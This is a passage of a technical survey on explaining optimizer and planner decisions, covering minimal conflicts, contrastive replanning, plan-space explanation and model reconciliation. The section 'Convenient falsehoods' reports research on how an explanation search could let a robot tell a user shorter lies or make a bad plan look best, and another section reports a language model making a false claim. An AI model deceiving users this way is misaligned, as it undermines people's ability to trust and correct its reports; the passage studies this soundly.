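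1. Task a takes 3 hours and b has to start by 6, so a starts by 3.
2. Task c takes 4 hours, so it can't finish before a has to start. It must go second, and starts at 3 or later.
3. Task d has to wait for c, so it can't start before 7, which is too late.

That is a good explanation by any standard, and a long way from the solver's log.

Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 Sudokus with a deliberate mistake, 100 small factory schedules with too little time, and 102 example models with a deliberate modelling error. The basic conversion was about 100 times faster than the best earlier method, and even their slowest version was at least ten times faster. The earlier method also ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 example models.

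The table compares the explanations on the problems that every method finished. Each cell gives the average number of steps, followed by the average number of constraints in the hardest step.

| Problems | Best earlier method | Basic conversion | Conversion with the most thorough stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory schedules | 2.1 steps, 1.0 | 24.3 steps, 2.7 | 2.2 steps, 1.0 |
| Sudokus | 37.2 steps, 1.2 | 85.9 steps, 7.5 | 62.6 steps, 3.4 |
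| Models with an error | 7.3 steps, 1.4 | 11.5 steps, 3.5 | 8.6 steps, 2.0 |

The thorough conversion is about as good as the earlier method for schedules, and much faster, but it is clearly worse for Sudokus. A solver's route to a contradiction may not be easy for people to follow, and cleaning it up afterwards only partly helps. The measures are also only counts. For example, most readers may be unable to follow a 63-step Sudoku explanation to the end, even if every step is easy.

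These problems are small by solvers' standards because Bleukx and colleagues chose sizes that the earlier method could handle. They expect their own method to handle larger problems, but it has the same weakness as the original step-wise explanations. If the solver's proof contained no facts about single variables, the conversion would reduce it to one enormous step. They call this unlikely, which seems fair for schedules and Sudokus, but the proof for a problem with many small projects might well contain almost none of these facts.

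### Arranging a conflict as a graph

Lera-Leri and colleagues keep the conflict whole but show how its constraints are related. They build a *graph of reasons* by drawing each constraint as a point, labelling it with a sentence from a template, such as "Activity 3 must be completed before activity 8 starts", and joining two points if their constraints share a variable. They prove that this graph is always connected. If it had separate pieces, the constraints within each piece could be satisfied on their own. Since the pieces would share no variables, all the constraints could then be satisfied together, and there would be no conflict.

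The graph is useful when each constraint concerns only a few variables, as in a timetable. It adds nothing for the three projects. *Fund A*, *Budget* and *Worth* all involve A, so the graph links each of them to the other two.

The method is often fast. Across 1,440 scheduling problems and eight types of question, the median time to find a conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. Finding a conflict took under a minute in more than 75% of cases. Times were less predictable for auctions, in which the optimizer chooses the most valuable combination of bids. For one type of auction with 100 or 200 bids, finding a conflict took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as finding the best solution.

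Lera-Leri and colleagues deliberately leave out how much worse the alternative would be, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer causes to numbers. That may be right in general, but the user loses useful information. For Gurobi's imaginary employee Amy, the useful part of the answer was that a gentler roster would cost only 7 more. A graph of reasons would show her that every roster with the new rule costs more, but not whether the difference was 7 or 7,000.

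### Having a language model write the explanation

In their 2026 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues use OpenAI's gpt-4o, a language model, to turn the graph into a paragraph. The model topped a public leaderboard in March 2025.

Their degree-planning data come from a real computing degree at Western Sydney University, with 82 courses over six semesters. When a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4, the conflict contains eight constraints besides the question. Two of the courses that build on Programming Fundamentals run only in spring, so the student could take neither of them before semester 6. The student needs at least one of the two before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn, and no autumn semester would remain after semester 6.

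The researchers compared two prompts on 130 questions about degrees and project schedules. Both prompts contained the question, part of the solution and the constraints in plain English. One also listed which constraints were connected. The main measure was completeness, the share of the constraints in the conflict that the model's text mentioned.

| | Constraints only | Constraints and connections |
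|---|---|---|
| Degree plans: completeness | 64% | 84% |
| Degree plans: average length | 62 words | 82 words |
| Project schedules: completeness | 69% | 85% |
| Project schedules: average length | 85 words | 107 words |

For conflicts with fewer than five constraints, gpt-4o wrote complete explanations even without the connections. The connections helped with larger conflicts. In the Programming Fundamentals example, gpt-4o mentioned all eight constraints when it was given the connections and only three when it wasn't. These results cover only gpt-4o and one simple style of prompt, and newer models may leave out much less.

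Completeness is also a questionable goal. The researchers cite the finding that people explain things to each other by selecting one or two reasons, and a paragraph with eight is a lot for a student to take in. The degree explanations scored almost 21 on a readability index that estimates how many years of education a reader needs, but the intended readers are undergraduates, who have far fewer. The researchers plan a study with students, which should show whether the longer explanations help.

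Completeness also doesn't measure whether the text is true, and the experiment did not produce a rate of false statements, but the paper describes one false statement. The researchers asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3, and gave the language model the degree plan and the course data but no conflict. It answered that placing the course there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. In fact, a plan with the course in semester 3 breaks no rule and is exactly as good as the optimizer's. The model's answer followed the question's assumption that something must be wrong with the alternative. The conflict search avoids this mistake because the new problem has a solution and therefore no conflict. The software can tell the student that semester 3 would be just as good, and solve the new problem to produce such a plan.

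## Asking a planner for the plan the user expected

Solving the new problem is useful even when the user's alternative turns out to be worse. From a conflict, the sponsor of A learns only that no set with A can match 15. If the software drops the requirement to match 15 and has the solver find the best set that includes A, the solver returns A alone, worth 10, and the sponsor can compare two complete answers. Researchers have studied this approach closely in automated planning, where an answer is a sequence of actions and a user can question any step.

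### What a list of actions leaves out

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a plan for an electricity network in which the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did so because demand would peak in the evening, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. The plan lists the action and its time, but not its connection to the evening peak.

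Fox and colleagues are hopeful about planning because its models describe what each action does without advising which to choose, so users can understand a model without knowing how planners work. But they say only that a planner's choices are transparent to its programmers, "at least". Even with linear programming, a well-understood method, they find it hard to explain results without appealing to authority.

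Users may ask six questions about a plan. They may ask why it contains an action, why it doesn't contain another one that they would have chosen, and why the planner's choice is cheaper or safer than theirs. They may also ask why something can't be done. The last two questions come up while a plan is running, when users may ask why the system has to replan now or why it doesn't. In one example, an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour observes at time 215 that two points on its route are not connected. The software records the facts that the planned actions depend on, so it can report that a move scheduled for time 401 has become impossible.

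If a user asks a planner "Why did you do A?", the answer "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true but too obvious to be useful. So are most translations of the planner's search into English. The purpose of an action in a short plan is usually plain, so Fox and colleagues think the question is likely to mean "Why did you do A, when I would have done B?"

### Which questions people asked

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues looked for evidence in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions:

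| What the participant asked | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why the plan includes an action | 75 |
| Why it uses one action instead of another that the participant named | 35 |
| Why it leaves out an action | 17 |
| Why an action happens when it does | 14 |
| Why two actions come in this order | 10 |
| Anything else | 17 |

The researchers count all but the last row, about 90% of the questions, as contrastive. That figure depends partly on how they sorted the questions. If a participant asked why the plan included an action but named no alternative, the researchers took the question to mean "rather than not including it". They had also told participants to ask only about the plan's decisions in two of the three animations. Participants could ask anything about the first animation, but 65 of those 67 questions were still "why" questions.

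### From a question to a second plan

Suppose a robot with a low battery must take a parcel from a depot to a shop. It can load the parcel (cost 1), charge its battery (2), drive over a hill (5, but only with a charged battery), drive round the hill (9) and unload (1). The planner's plan is to load, charge, drive over the hill and unload, at a total cost of 9. A user who expected the robot to set off at once asks, "Why charge?"

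Krarup and colleagues turn such a question into a restriction on the model, in this case that the robot must not charge. They write the restriction in the planner's own language, so that the same planner can solve the restricted problem without any changes:

1. Add a fact, "the robot has not charged", which is true at the start.
2. Make the charging action turn that fact false.
3. Add the fact to the goal, so that the parcel must be in the shop and the robot must still not have charged.

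The lowest-cost plan that meets the new goal is to load, drive round the hill and unload, which has a cost of 11. A separate program checks that this plan is also valid in the original model. The user sees both plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark which actions are new, missing or rescheduled.

Other questions need other restrictions. To force an action into the plan, the method adds a fact that only this action can make true and includes that fact in the goal. To limit an action to certain hours, it adds a fact that is true only during those hours and makes the action depend on it. To replace one action with another, it runs the original plan up to the action being replaced, carries out the user's action instead and plans again from there.

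| Question about the robot | Restriction | New plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why charge? | No charging | Load, drive round, unload | 11 |
| Why load before charging? | Charge before loading | Charge, load, drive over, unload | 9 |
| Why charge after loading, rather than driving straight over the hill? | Drive over the hill right after loading | None, because the battery is low | – |

The user learns that charging adds 2 to the plan's cost but saves 4 on the road, that the order of loading and charging made no difference, and that skipping the charge rules out the hill. These answers are fully satisfactory for a plan this small.

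Users can also question the new plan, which adds a second restriction to the first. Krarup and colleagues point out that enough restrictions can lead to any valid plan, since in the extreme case the user could replace the planner's actions one by one, though the user would then have done the planning. They tested 30 benchmark problems with up to 12 random questions in a row. In 20 of the problems, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes after the twelfth question.

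### One question, several restrictions

The software finds a plan that satisfies the restriction, which may not be what the user meant. In the researchers' main example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets to shelves in a warehouse, and a robot has to prepare a shelf before anyone can put a pallet on it. In the best plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets.

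Suppose the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4. If the only restriction is that Tom must prepare it, the planner sends him there first and then continues much as before. The plan takes 23 minutes, and the detour achieves nothing. A user who suggests an action presumably expects it to be useful, so Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter version. It marks every fact that the suggested action brings about, marks whatever later actions achieve using marked facts, and requires at least one goal to be marked.

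The stricter version produces a 29-minute plan. Tom prepares shelf 4, carries a pallet there, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to its real destination. The delivery technically depends on shelf 4, but the plan would still work without that stop. So the same question makes the user's idea look 3 or 9 minutes worse, depending on the version. Neither plan shows that the task doesn't need shelf 4, which is probably the useful answer.

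A planner can also satisfy the wording of a question without producing the plan the user had in mind. When a user asks why Jerry delivers the first pallet before the second, the software forbids that order. In the new plan, Jerry delivers only the second pallet and Tom delivers the first. Fox and colleagues had already warned of a simpler problem, in which the planner takes the user's suggested action, undoes it and returns to the original plan. Forbidding a return to the state before that action doesn't solve the problem, because the planner can rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

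### When the second plan is a poor one

The comparison is fair only if the planner does about equally well on both problems. Many planners do not guarantee the best plan, and no method can always find it for problems that involve time and quantities.

Krarup and colleagues used random questions to generate 840 restricted problems from 12 benchmark problems, and gave the planner three minutes to solve most of them. The restrictions rarely made users wait much longer, but the planner found no plan in time for 86 problems. On the harder benchmarks, many restricted plans were better than the original. In one case, replacing a single action at random cut a plan's length from 256 to 171.

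A user who asks "Why not B?" and receives a better plan learns that there was no good reason to avoid B and that the original plan could have been improved. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the planner does badly on the restricted problem, the user's idea looks worse than it is, and the comparison doesn't show this.

The method for replacing an action adds its own bias because it keeps the early part of the original plan, which the planner chose to support the action the user wants to remove. Questions about replacing an action lengthened plans more on average than any other type, and one added 2,541 to a plan of length 2,880. Some of the added length may come from the user's suggestion itself, but the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the bias.

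It is also unclear what to conclude when the planner returns no plan. The low battery explains why the robot has none, but running out of time doesn't show whether the user's idea would work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* covers systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a rising water level, for which no general method can decide whether a plan exists. It proposes a separate analysis to prove that no plan exists, and repeated replanning to find the best comparison plan the planner can provide.

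### A worse plan without a reason

Even a perfect planner may not answer the user's question. Fox and colleagues show this with two Mars-style rovers that must send back rock data, soil data and an image. In the original plan, which takes 53 time units, Rover 0 samples the rock and Rover 1 does the rest. The user asks why Rover 0 takes the rock sample.

1. The researchers remove that action and plan again. Rover 1 now does everything, which takes 63 units. The answer is that not using Rover 0 leads to a worse plan, but it doesn't explain why Rover 0 has become idle.
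2. They require Rover 0 to do something. In the new plan it drives to the rock, does nothing there, and Rover 1 still does all the work in 63 units.
3. They require Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock. The planner finds no plan.

Sampling the rock is the only useful job Rover 0 can do, because it cannot reach the soil and only the camera on Rover 1 can take the image. The researchers had to find this explanation by reading the problem; three rounds of replanning only narrowed down where to look.

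Sometimes the second plan does reveal the reason. In the warehouse, Tom drives away from shelf 1 after preparing it, which looks like a wasted trip. If the user forbids it, the second plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20, and Tom has to fetch the second pallet. A user who studies this plan can work out that Tom was making room for Jerry, because only one robot fits at a shelf. But the software only colours the actions that differ, so the user has to work out the reason alone. People who tried it wanted more than this, and one expected a good explanation to contain "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

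Better presentation solves part of this. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) compares two plans by cost, duration and number of tasks, infers which is better, and generates a text that covers only the differences, so a user would no longer need to read two lists. However, "this plan is faster and has fewer tasks" still only describes the result of the comparison. For the rovers, the text would not mention the soil that Rover 0 cannot reach.

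### Goals that cannot all be met

Another weakness of a single comparison plan is that it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question, and a different comparison plan might have given up something else. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, instead look for properties shared by every plan that does what the user wants. They work on problems in which not all goals can be achieved, for example because time or money is short. If the user asks why the plan does not achieve a goal, they answer with the other goals that achieving it would make impossible.

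Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the example of a parent with three goals for an afternoon: go shopping, cook dinner, and take the children to their sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, and there is time for only one of them. The planner can achieve any single goal, or combine shopping with either dinner or the match.

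The only minimal conflict is therefore the pair {dinner, match}. The paper's formal notation lists {dinner} and {match} as separate conflicts, which would mean that neither goal was possible even alone, but its text and definition both require the pair. The correction sets are {dinner} and {match}, since dropping either goal makes the rest achievable. Minimal conflicts and correction sets are defined here as in the previous section, with goals in place of constraints.

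Suppose the current plan includes only the match. The software answers questions about dinner as follows:

| Question | How the software finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | Take the conflicts that involve only dinner and goals already in the plan, then remove dinner | It clashes with the match |
| What if I insist on dinner? | The same | You can no longer go to the match |
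| Can I cook dinner? | The same | No |
| How can I cook dinner? | Take the correction sets without dinner, then remove goals that the plan already misses | Give up the match |

If the parent asks why shopping is missing, the software finds no conflict between shopping and the match. It answers that shopping can be added without giving up anything.

The "no" in the third row could be misleading. Fouilhé and colleagues based their question types on interviews with future users at a manufacturing company, where the planners took "Can I?" to mean "without giving up anything I already have". A parent who takes the "no" literally will conclude that dinner is impossible, although the answer to "How can I?" shows that it is possible.

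With only one conflict, "why not" and "how" lead to the same goal, but with more than one they can differ. Treat each of the three projects as a goal and the budget as a fixed limit. A and B together cost 11, which is over budget, and so do A and C, so there are two minimal conflicts, {A, B} and {A, C}. The correction sets are {A} and {B, C}. The optimizer has funded B and C. The answer to "Why not A?" is that A conflicts with B and also with C, and either conflict is enough to keep A out. The answer to "How could we fund A?" is to give up both B and C.

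This explains well what the fund would give up by funding A, without using the figures for worth. It leaves the fund to judge whether A matters more than B and C together, which suits people who haven't settled their priorities. But someone who asks why the optimizer preferred B and C also needs to know that together they are worth 15, while A is worth 10.

Goals can be more complicated than a list of errands. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues) extends the approach to other properties a plan may have. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of "never bring kids shopping". Once such a goal is formalized, the system can report which other goals conflict with it.

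The user's question still has to be translated into formal terms, and Fouilhé and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to do this. They checked 100 translations by hand and found that the model had identified both the type of question and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the mistakes, the model either asked for clarification unnecessarily or answered without consulting the conflicts when it should have. They did not measure whether the model's summaries of the conflicts were correct.

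### Too many conflicts, and no reasons for them

Finding the conflicts can take a lot of computation. Eifler reports in a doctoral thesis that the effort grows in much the same way as the effort of planning with too many goals. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) points out that finding every conflict amounts to preparing answers to all questions of the form "Why does the plan not do this?" Users then don't have to wait after each question.

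The trouble is that there may be a great many answers. Fouilhé and colleagues ran an experiment comparing two ways of presenting such explanations. One task was to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals, and they found that it had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 correction sets. The practice task had eight goals, two conflicts and six correction sets.

Suppose there are 19 goals and each takes up a ninth of the available time. Any nine fit but no ten do, so every set of ten is a minimal conflict, and there are 92,378 such sets. A person would explain them all by saying "there's time for nine", which is shorter than any one of the conflicts. The software can't give that explanation because it can only output sets of goals.

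The software therefore has to select which conflicts to report. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* reports only those that contain a goal the user has just added, which makes sense when adding that goal made the problem unsolvable. Fouilhé and colleagues let the language model choose, and its instructions include examples of which conflicts to mention. One conflict is enough to explain why a goal is missing, but for project A it would not show that both B and C have to be dropped.

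A conflict between goals, like a conflict between constraints, doesn't show why they clash. "Dinner clashes with the match" satisfies the parent because everyone knows what time dinner is. If a user of the two rovers added the goal of having Rover 0 collect the soil, the software could report that this goal is impossible by itself, but not that the reason is that the rover cannot reach the soil. The answers also cover only goals that somebody has entered. If the parent really objects to the long drive home from the match in the dark, and no goal mentions the drive, it will not appear in any conflict.

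## Correcting the user's picture of the problem

Every explanation so far starts from the system's model, which confuses a user who has a different problem in mind. Suppose the user believes that A costs 5 instead of 6, and that C is worth 6 instead of 7. If the software answers "Why not A?" by finding the best set that includes A, it returns A alone, worth 10. This looks like a mistake to the user, who thinks A and B together cost 10 and are worth 18.

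Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose correcting the user's beliefs instead. A plan that is best in the planner's model can look wrong in the user's, so their software searches for the smallest set of corrections after which the plan looks best to the user too. They call this *model reconciliation*. (The method of replanning under the user's restriction leaves the user's beliefs alone and changes the planner's problem.)

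This user has two false beliefs, so the software has four possible corrections to compare:

| What the software corrects | Best set in the user's model | Does B with C look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B, worth 18 | No |
| C's worth | A and B, worth 18 | No |
| A's cost | B and C, worth 14 | Yes |
| Both | B and C, worth 15 | Yes |

The shortest answer that works is "A costs 6". The user can then work out that B doesn't fit alongside A, since A leaves only 4 units and B costs 5.

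### Complete, minimal and monotonic corrections

Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in M. The planner's plan needs explaining if C(π, M) is higher than C*(M) when M is the user's model. There are three definitions to keep apart:

- A correction is *complete* if C(π, M′) = C*(M′) in the corrected model M′, so the user can't find anything better.
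- It is *minimally complete* if no complete correction makes fewer changes.
- It is *monotonic* if it is complete and stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about later.

Correcting every difference is always complete, but it can give the user many irrelevant facts. Correcting only what the user believes about the actions in the plan is shorter, but it can leave out a correction the user needs. For the projects, it would correct the figures for B and C but not for A, which the optimizer didn't choose. The user would learn that C is worth 7 but would still think A with B was better.

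Chakraborti and colleagues use a robot called Fetch to show why monotonic corrections matter. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, and tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A user who doesn't know these constraints thinks tucking the arm is a waste of time. One correction, that the robot can't drive with its arm out, is enough to justify the tucking.

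Later the user finds out that the robot must also be crouching. They still don't know that tucking makes it crouch, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. The shortest monotonic correction states that the robot must crouch before driving and that tucking makes it crouch, but it does not contain the minimal correction.

The same thing can happen with the projects if a user's mistakes cancel out. A user who believes that A costs 7 and the budget is 11 already thinks B with C is the best choice, so the minimal correction is empty. If they then see an invoice showing that A costs 6, A with B will seem affordable. Telling them at the start that the budget is 10 would have prevented this.

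### Searching over models

To find a minimal correction, the software starts from the user's model and tries each change towards the planner's model on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on. It solves the problem again each time and stops at the first model in which the planner's plan is best. It starts with the changes most likely to matter, which are those involving actions in the planner's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user. For the projects, it therefore tries correcting A's cost early.

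The search for a monotonic correction instead starts from the planner's model and puts the user's errors back, looking for the largest set that does no harm, whether all of its errors are put back or only some. The correction fixes all the other errors. Putting back the belief that C is worth 6 is harmless, but putting back the belief that A costs 5 is not, so the monotonic correction here is also "A costs 6". Once a set of errors spoils the plan, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, this reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

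To test the searches, the researchers simulated users by randomly deleting parts of standard planning models. With ten deletions, a minimal correction needed one to three changes and a monotonic one needed one to five. In delivery problems, the user had to be told about four or five of five deletions. Search time also grew quickly with the number of differences. For one block-stacking problem, the minimal search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

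Some of this computation looks unavoidable. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that finding minimal corrections is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems that theorists believe is harder than NP. Better methods still help in practice. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) restates the task in logic, as finding a part of the system's knowledge that lets the user's knowledge imply the conclusion. This method was much faster when explanations were long or the two models differed a lot, and it also works outside planning.

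### When there is no plan at all

A user may also expect a plan when the planner reports that none exists. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover that must collect a rock sample and a soil sample. The mission controller asks why the rover doesn't take the rock from point P4 and the soil from P7, unaware that some of the ground is too rough to cross.

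Their software doesn't need the controller's exact model. It assumes that the controller has the planner's model with some kinds of fact missing, and it works from a list of what could be missing, such as which paths are passable and which rovers carry which equipment. It then takes three steps:

1. It starts with the most simplified models in which a plan exists, and adds back as few kinds of fact as it can until no plan is left. Here the facts about passable paths are enough.
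2. It returns to a slightly simpler model, which still has plans, and finds subgoals that all those plans must reach, such as being at P4.
3. It adds the facts from step 1 again, tests the subgoals in order, and reports the first one that the rover can't achieve.

The controller learns that the rover can't get to P4 because some paths are impassable. Repeated replanning did not produce this kind of reason for Fox and colleagues' two rovers. The software doesn't need to know exactly what the controller believes, because facts that rule out every plan in a simplified model also rule out every plan in any more detailed version of it.

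The method handled all 40 test problems within the 100-minute limit, with average times from 8 seconds to 34 minutes depending on the type of problem. Some explanations were long, and for one type of problem they had to include about 843 of the 881 available pieces of information.

In two surveys, participants read a conversation in which Bob explains to Alice why her suggestion for a delivery won't work. Of 39 people, 37 preferred an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal to one that listed three failed plans. In the other survey, with 60 valid responses, about three quarters wanted the subgoal included, but 44% wanted a failed plan alongside it. Both surveys measured preferences, and neither tested whether people understood the problem better. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends reconciliation to unsolvable problems with continuous change, and uses minimal conflicts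 to find what the user needs to know.

### Testing corrections on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested their own method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2019). In their scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside has only the old map. Rubble has blocked some routes, and collapsed walls have opened others.

In one experiment, 22 students played the robot and each justified 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. When the researchers asked only that the route look correct and optimal, most participants marked every difference. When they also asked for as little information as possible, most produced minimal complete corrections. So people can explain this way, but the researchers had expected them to keep it short without being asked, and most didn't.

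Many participants also added written comments. Some compared the route's cost with the costs of particular alternatives, which a list of corrections doesn't include. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their outdated map, could ask for an explanation, and then judged whether the route was optimal or merely workable. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Skipping carried no penalty. The researchers told participants they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, though none of the routes were impossible.

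Participants who asked for an explanation chose correctly in the vast majority of cases. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and more than half strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more.

I would be wary of reading much into that accuracy figure.

The paper reports results only for people who had asked for an explanation, with no comparison group. For complete corrections, the right answer was also always "optimal", so anyone inclined to believe the robot would have done well. Growing trust is an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy.

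The theory also predicted badly when people would want an explanation. People didn't ask for one in about 40% of cases where their own map showed a better route, and they did ask in about a third of cases where the route was the best on their map. The researchers attributed both results partly to the limits of human inference, and the extra requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution.

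A robot can also avoid explaining by taking the route the commander expects. In the 2018 preprint of the study, the robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that already looked best to the commander needed none but cost 16.

### Guessing what the user believes

The method suits the rescue scenario because the robot and the commander start with the same blueprint, so the robot knows what the commander's map shows. A fund rarely knows what a sponsor believes about 30 projects. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) acknowledge that the planner can only estimate the user's model, and that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning models). They outline ways to handle this uncertainty, including asking the user questions.

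In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), researchers trained a decision tree on people's reactions instead of writing down the user's model. They showed online participants a robot's actions with various explanatory messages and recorded which actions people still found puzzling. The tree scored 0.935 on average on answers held back from training. It predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough to justify a detour, because people would infer that the box was fragile. The data came from 38 people, after the researchers excluded seven who found nothing puzzling.

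The case is harder when a user has every figure right but hasn't noticed that A leaves 4 units unused. Their model is the same as the planner's, so the minimal correction is empty. The basic theory assumes that users can find the best plan in their own model. Nobody can do that with 30 projects, so a user with perfect information may still ask "Why not A?"

### Errors that stay in place

By design, a minimal correction leaves out errors that don't affect the current plan. After hearing that A costs 6, the user still thinks C is worth 6. If a new project arrived that cost 5 and was worth 7, they would expect it to replace C, but the two would actually tie.

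Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe a robot on its way to photograph a swimming pool. When its commander asks about its odd route, it reports rubble in two places. The commander later notices that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way, and the robot has to add that this way is blocked too. A monotonic correction, one that stays valid whatever the commander learns later, would have settled the matter at the start and been no longer than the one the robot gave.

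People may change more of their beliefs than a correction requires. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), 62 online participants explained contradictions in nine short problems. Their explanations often implied bigger changes than necessary, such as giving up a general rule instead of a single fact. A user who is told that A costs 6 might decide that all their prices are out of date.

### Convenient falsehoods

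The search gives true explanations only because its designers allow only changes towards the planner's model. Without that condition, any change that makes the plan look best will do. For the user who thinks A costs 5, the false message "A is worth 5" works as well as the true one, because A with B would then be worth 13 in the user's model and B with C would be worth 14. Both messages make one change, so a search for the shortest could return either.

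A lie is sometimes shorter than a true explanation. The robot on its way to the pool needs two true corrections, but it could instead make one false claim, that a certain door is blocked. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also point out that the same search could convince a user that a bad plan was the best available. They stress that somebody would have to program such behaviour on purpose, except for the omissions that come with keeping explanations short.

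Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online participants about similar white lies in a rescue team. Opinion was split, with few people in the middle. About 60% approved when the misled teammate was a robot. Approval of lying to a human fell once participants heard that the teammate would find out. The participants were reacting to an imagined rescue with limited time to talk, and the sponsor of a rejected project might be less forgiving.

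### When the planner is wrong

Reconciliation moves the user's beliefs towards the planner's model, even when the model is wrong. If the 6 is a typing error and A really costs 5, the user was right about the price, but the software still "corrects" them. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* acknowledges that the planner's model may be wrong and that the planner can base its explanations only on that model. Later versions keep this asymmetry. For example, *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to the user's beliefs but treats the system's knowledge as certain.

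So the method can't show that a model is wrong, which users need to be able to notice. It can still help by accident. "A costs 6" is a specific claim that a sponsor with an invoice for 5 can dispute, whereas a minimal conflict would have identified only the budget constraint as a whole. The 2017 paper briefly notes that the user could respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model. But this works only if the user's belief differs from the planner's and the difference affects the plan. If the sponsor copied the wrong price from the fund's own website, the two models agree, so the software finds no difference to report.

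## Saying what would have to change

A sponsor who accepts every figure in the fund's model may still want to know which figures determined the result, and how much one of them would have to change before A was selected. For decades, operations researchers have answered questions like this with *sensitivity reports*, which show how the best solution responds to changes in the data. Their best-known entry is the *shadow price*, the rate at which the best value rises as a limit is loosened.

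### The price of one more unit of budget

Shadow prices are exact in problems without whole-number choices. If the user could buy parts of projects, the best choice would be A and four fifths of B, worth 16.4. Another unit of budget would buy another fifth of B, worth 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, which is the budget's shadow price. This price applies to budgets from 6, enough for A alone, to 11, enough for both A and B. Beyond 11, the extra money goes to C and the shadow price drops to 1.4.

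When the user has to buy whole projects, 1.6 is too low in both directions. One more unit raises the best value by 3, to 18, and one less lowers it by 5, to 10.

| Budget | Best value with parts of projects | Best set of whole projects | Its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2 | A | 10 |
| 9 | 14.8 | A | 10 |
| 10 | 16.4 | B and C | 15 |
| 11 | 18 | A and B | 18 |
| 12 | 19.4 | A and B | 18 |
| 16 | 25 | A, B and C | 25 |

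When projects can be partly funded, every extra unit of money buys something, but when they can't, extra money goes unspent until there is enough for a better set of whole projects. The best achievable value therefore rises in uneven steps, not at a single rate. A manager relying on the shadow price would refuse to borrow one more unit for 2 and miss a gain of 3.

The shadow price is still a fair average, since the best value rises by 15 between budgets of 6 and 16 whether or not projects can be partly funded. With hundreds of small projects, the best value would rise in smaller steps, and the shadow price could be a decent estimate of how much value more money adds, though it couldn't be used to predict which projects would get the money.

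The rest of the sensitivity report is less help. It describes the relaxed choice, in which A comes first, so it can't explain why the fund chose C and rejected A. It shows that A's worth could fall to 9.6 before the relaxed choice changed, and that C would have to be worth 8 to get any money.

### Fitting formulas to nearby cases

Another way to measure sensitivity is to change the data many times, solve every version and summarise the results. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) does this with a method called CLEMO. It typically generates 1,000 versions of a problem with slightly different data, solves them, and fits simple formulas that predict the best value and each decision. Versions close to the original count for more in the fit. The formulas then show which figures carry the most weight. The method needs the problem's objective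 and constraints as well as the solver's answers, but it doesn't depend on how the solver found them, so it also works with software that doesn't guarantee the best solution.

Formulas fitted separately can contradict each other. In one small example, two quantities can together use at most 10 units of a resource, but the separate formulas predict quantities that would use 11.7. CLEMO therefore adds a penalty when the predicted decisions break a constraint or don't add up to the predicted best value.

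On 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each, this cut the contradictions about the best value by more than half and removed over 99% of the constraint violations, but it raised the prediction error by 10 to 12%. On a delivery problem with 16 customers, the contradictions shrank by only 3 to 5%. The explanation for that problem was that the total cost depends mainly on the distance to customers far from the depot, which most dispatchers could have guessed. These tests evaluated the formulas but did not check whether reading them helped users understand a decision.

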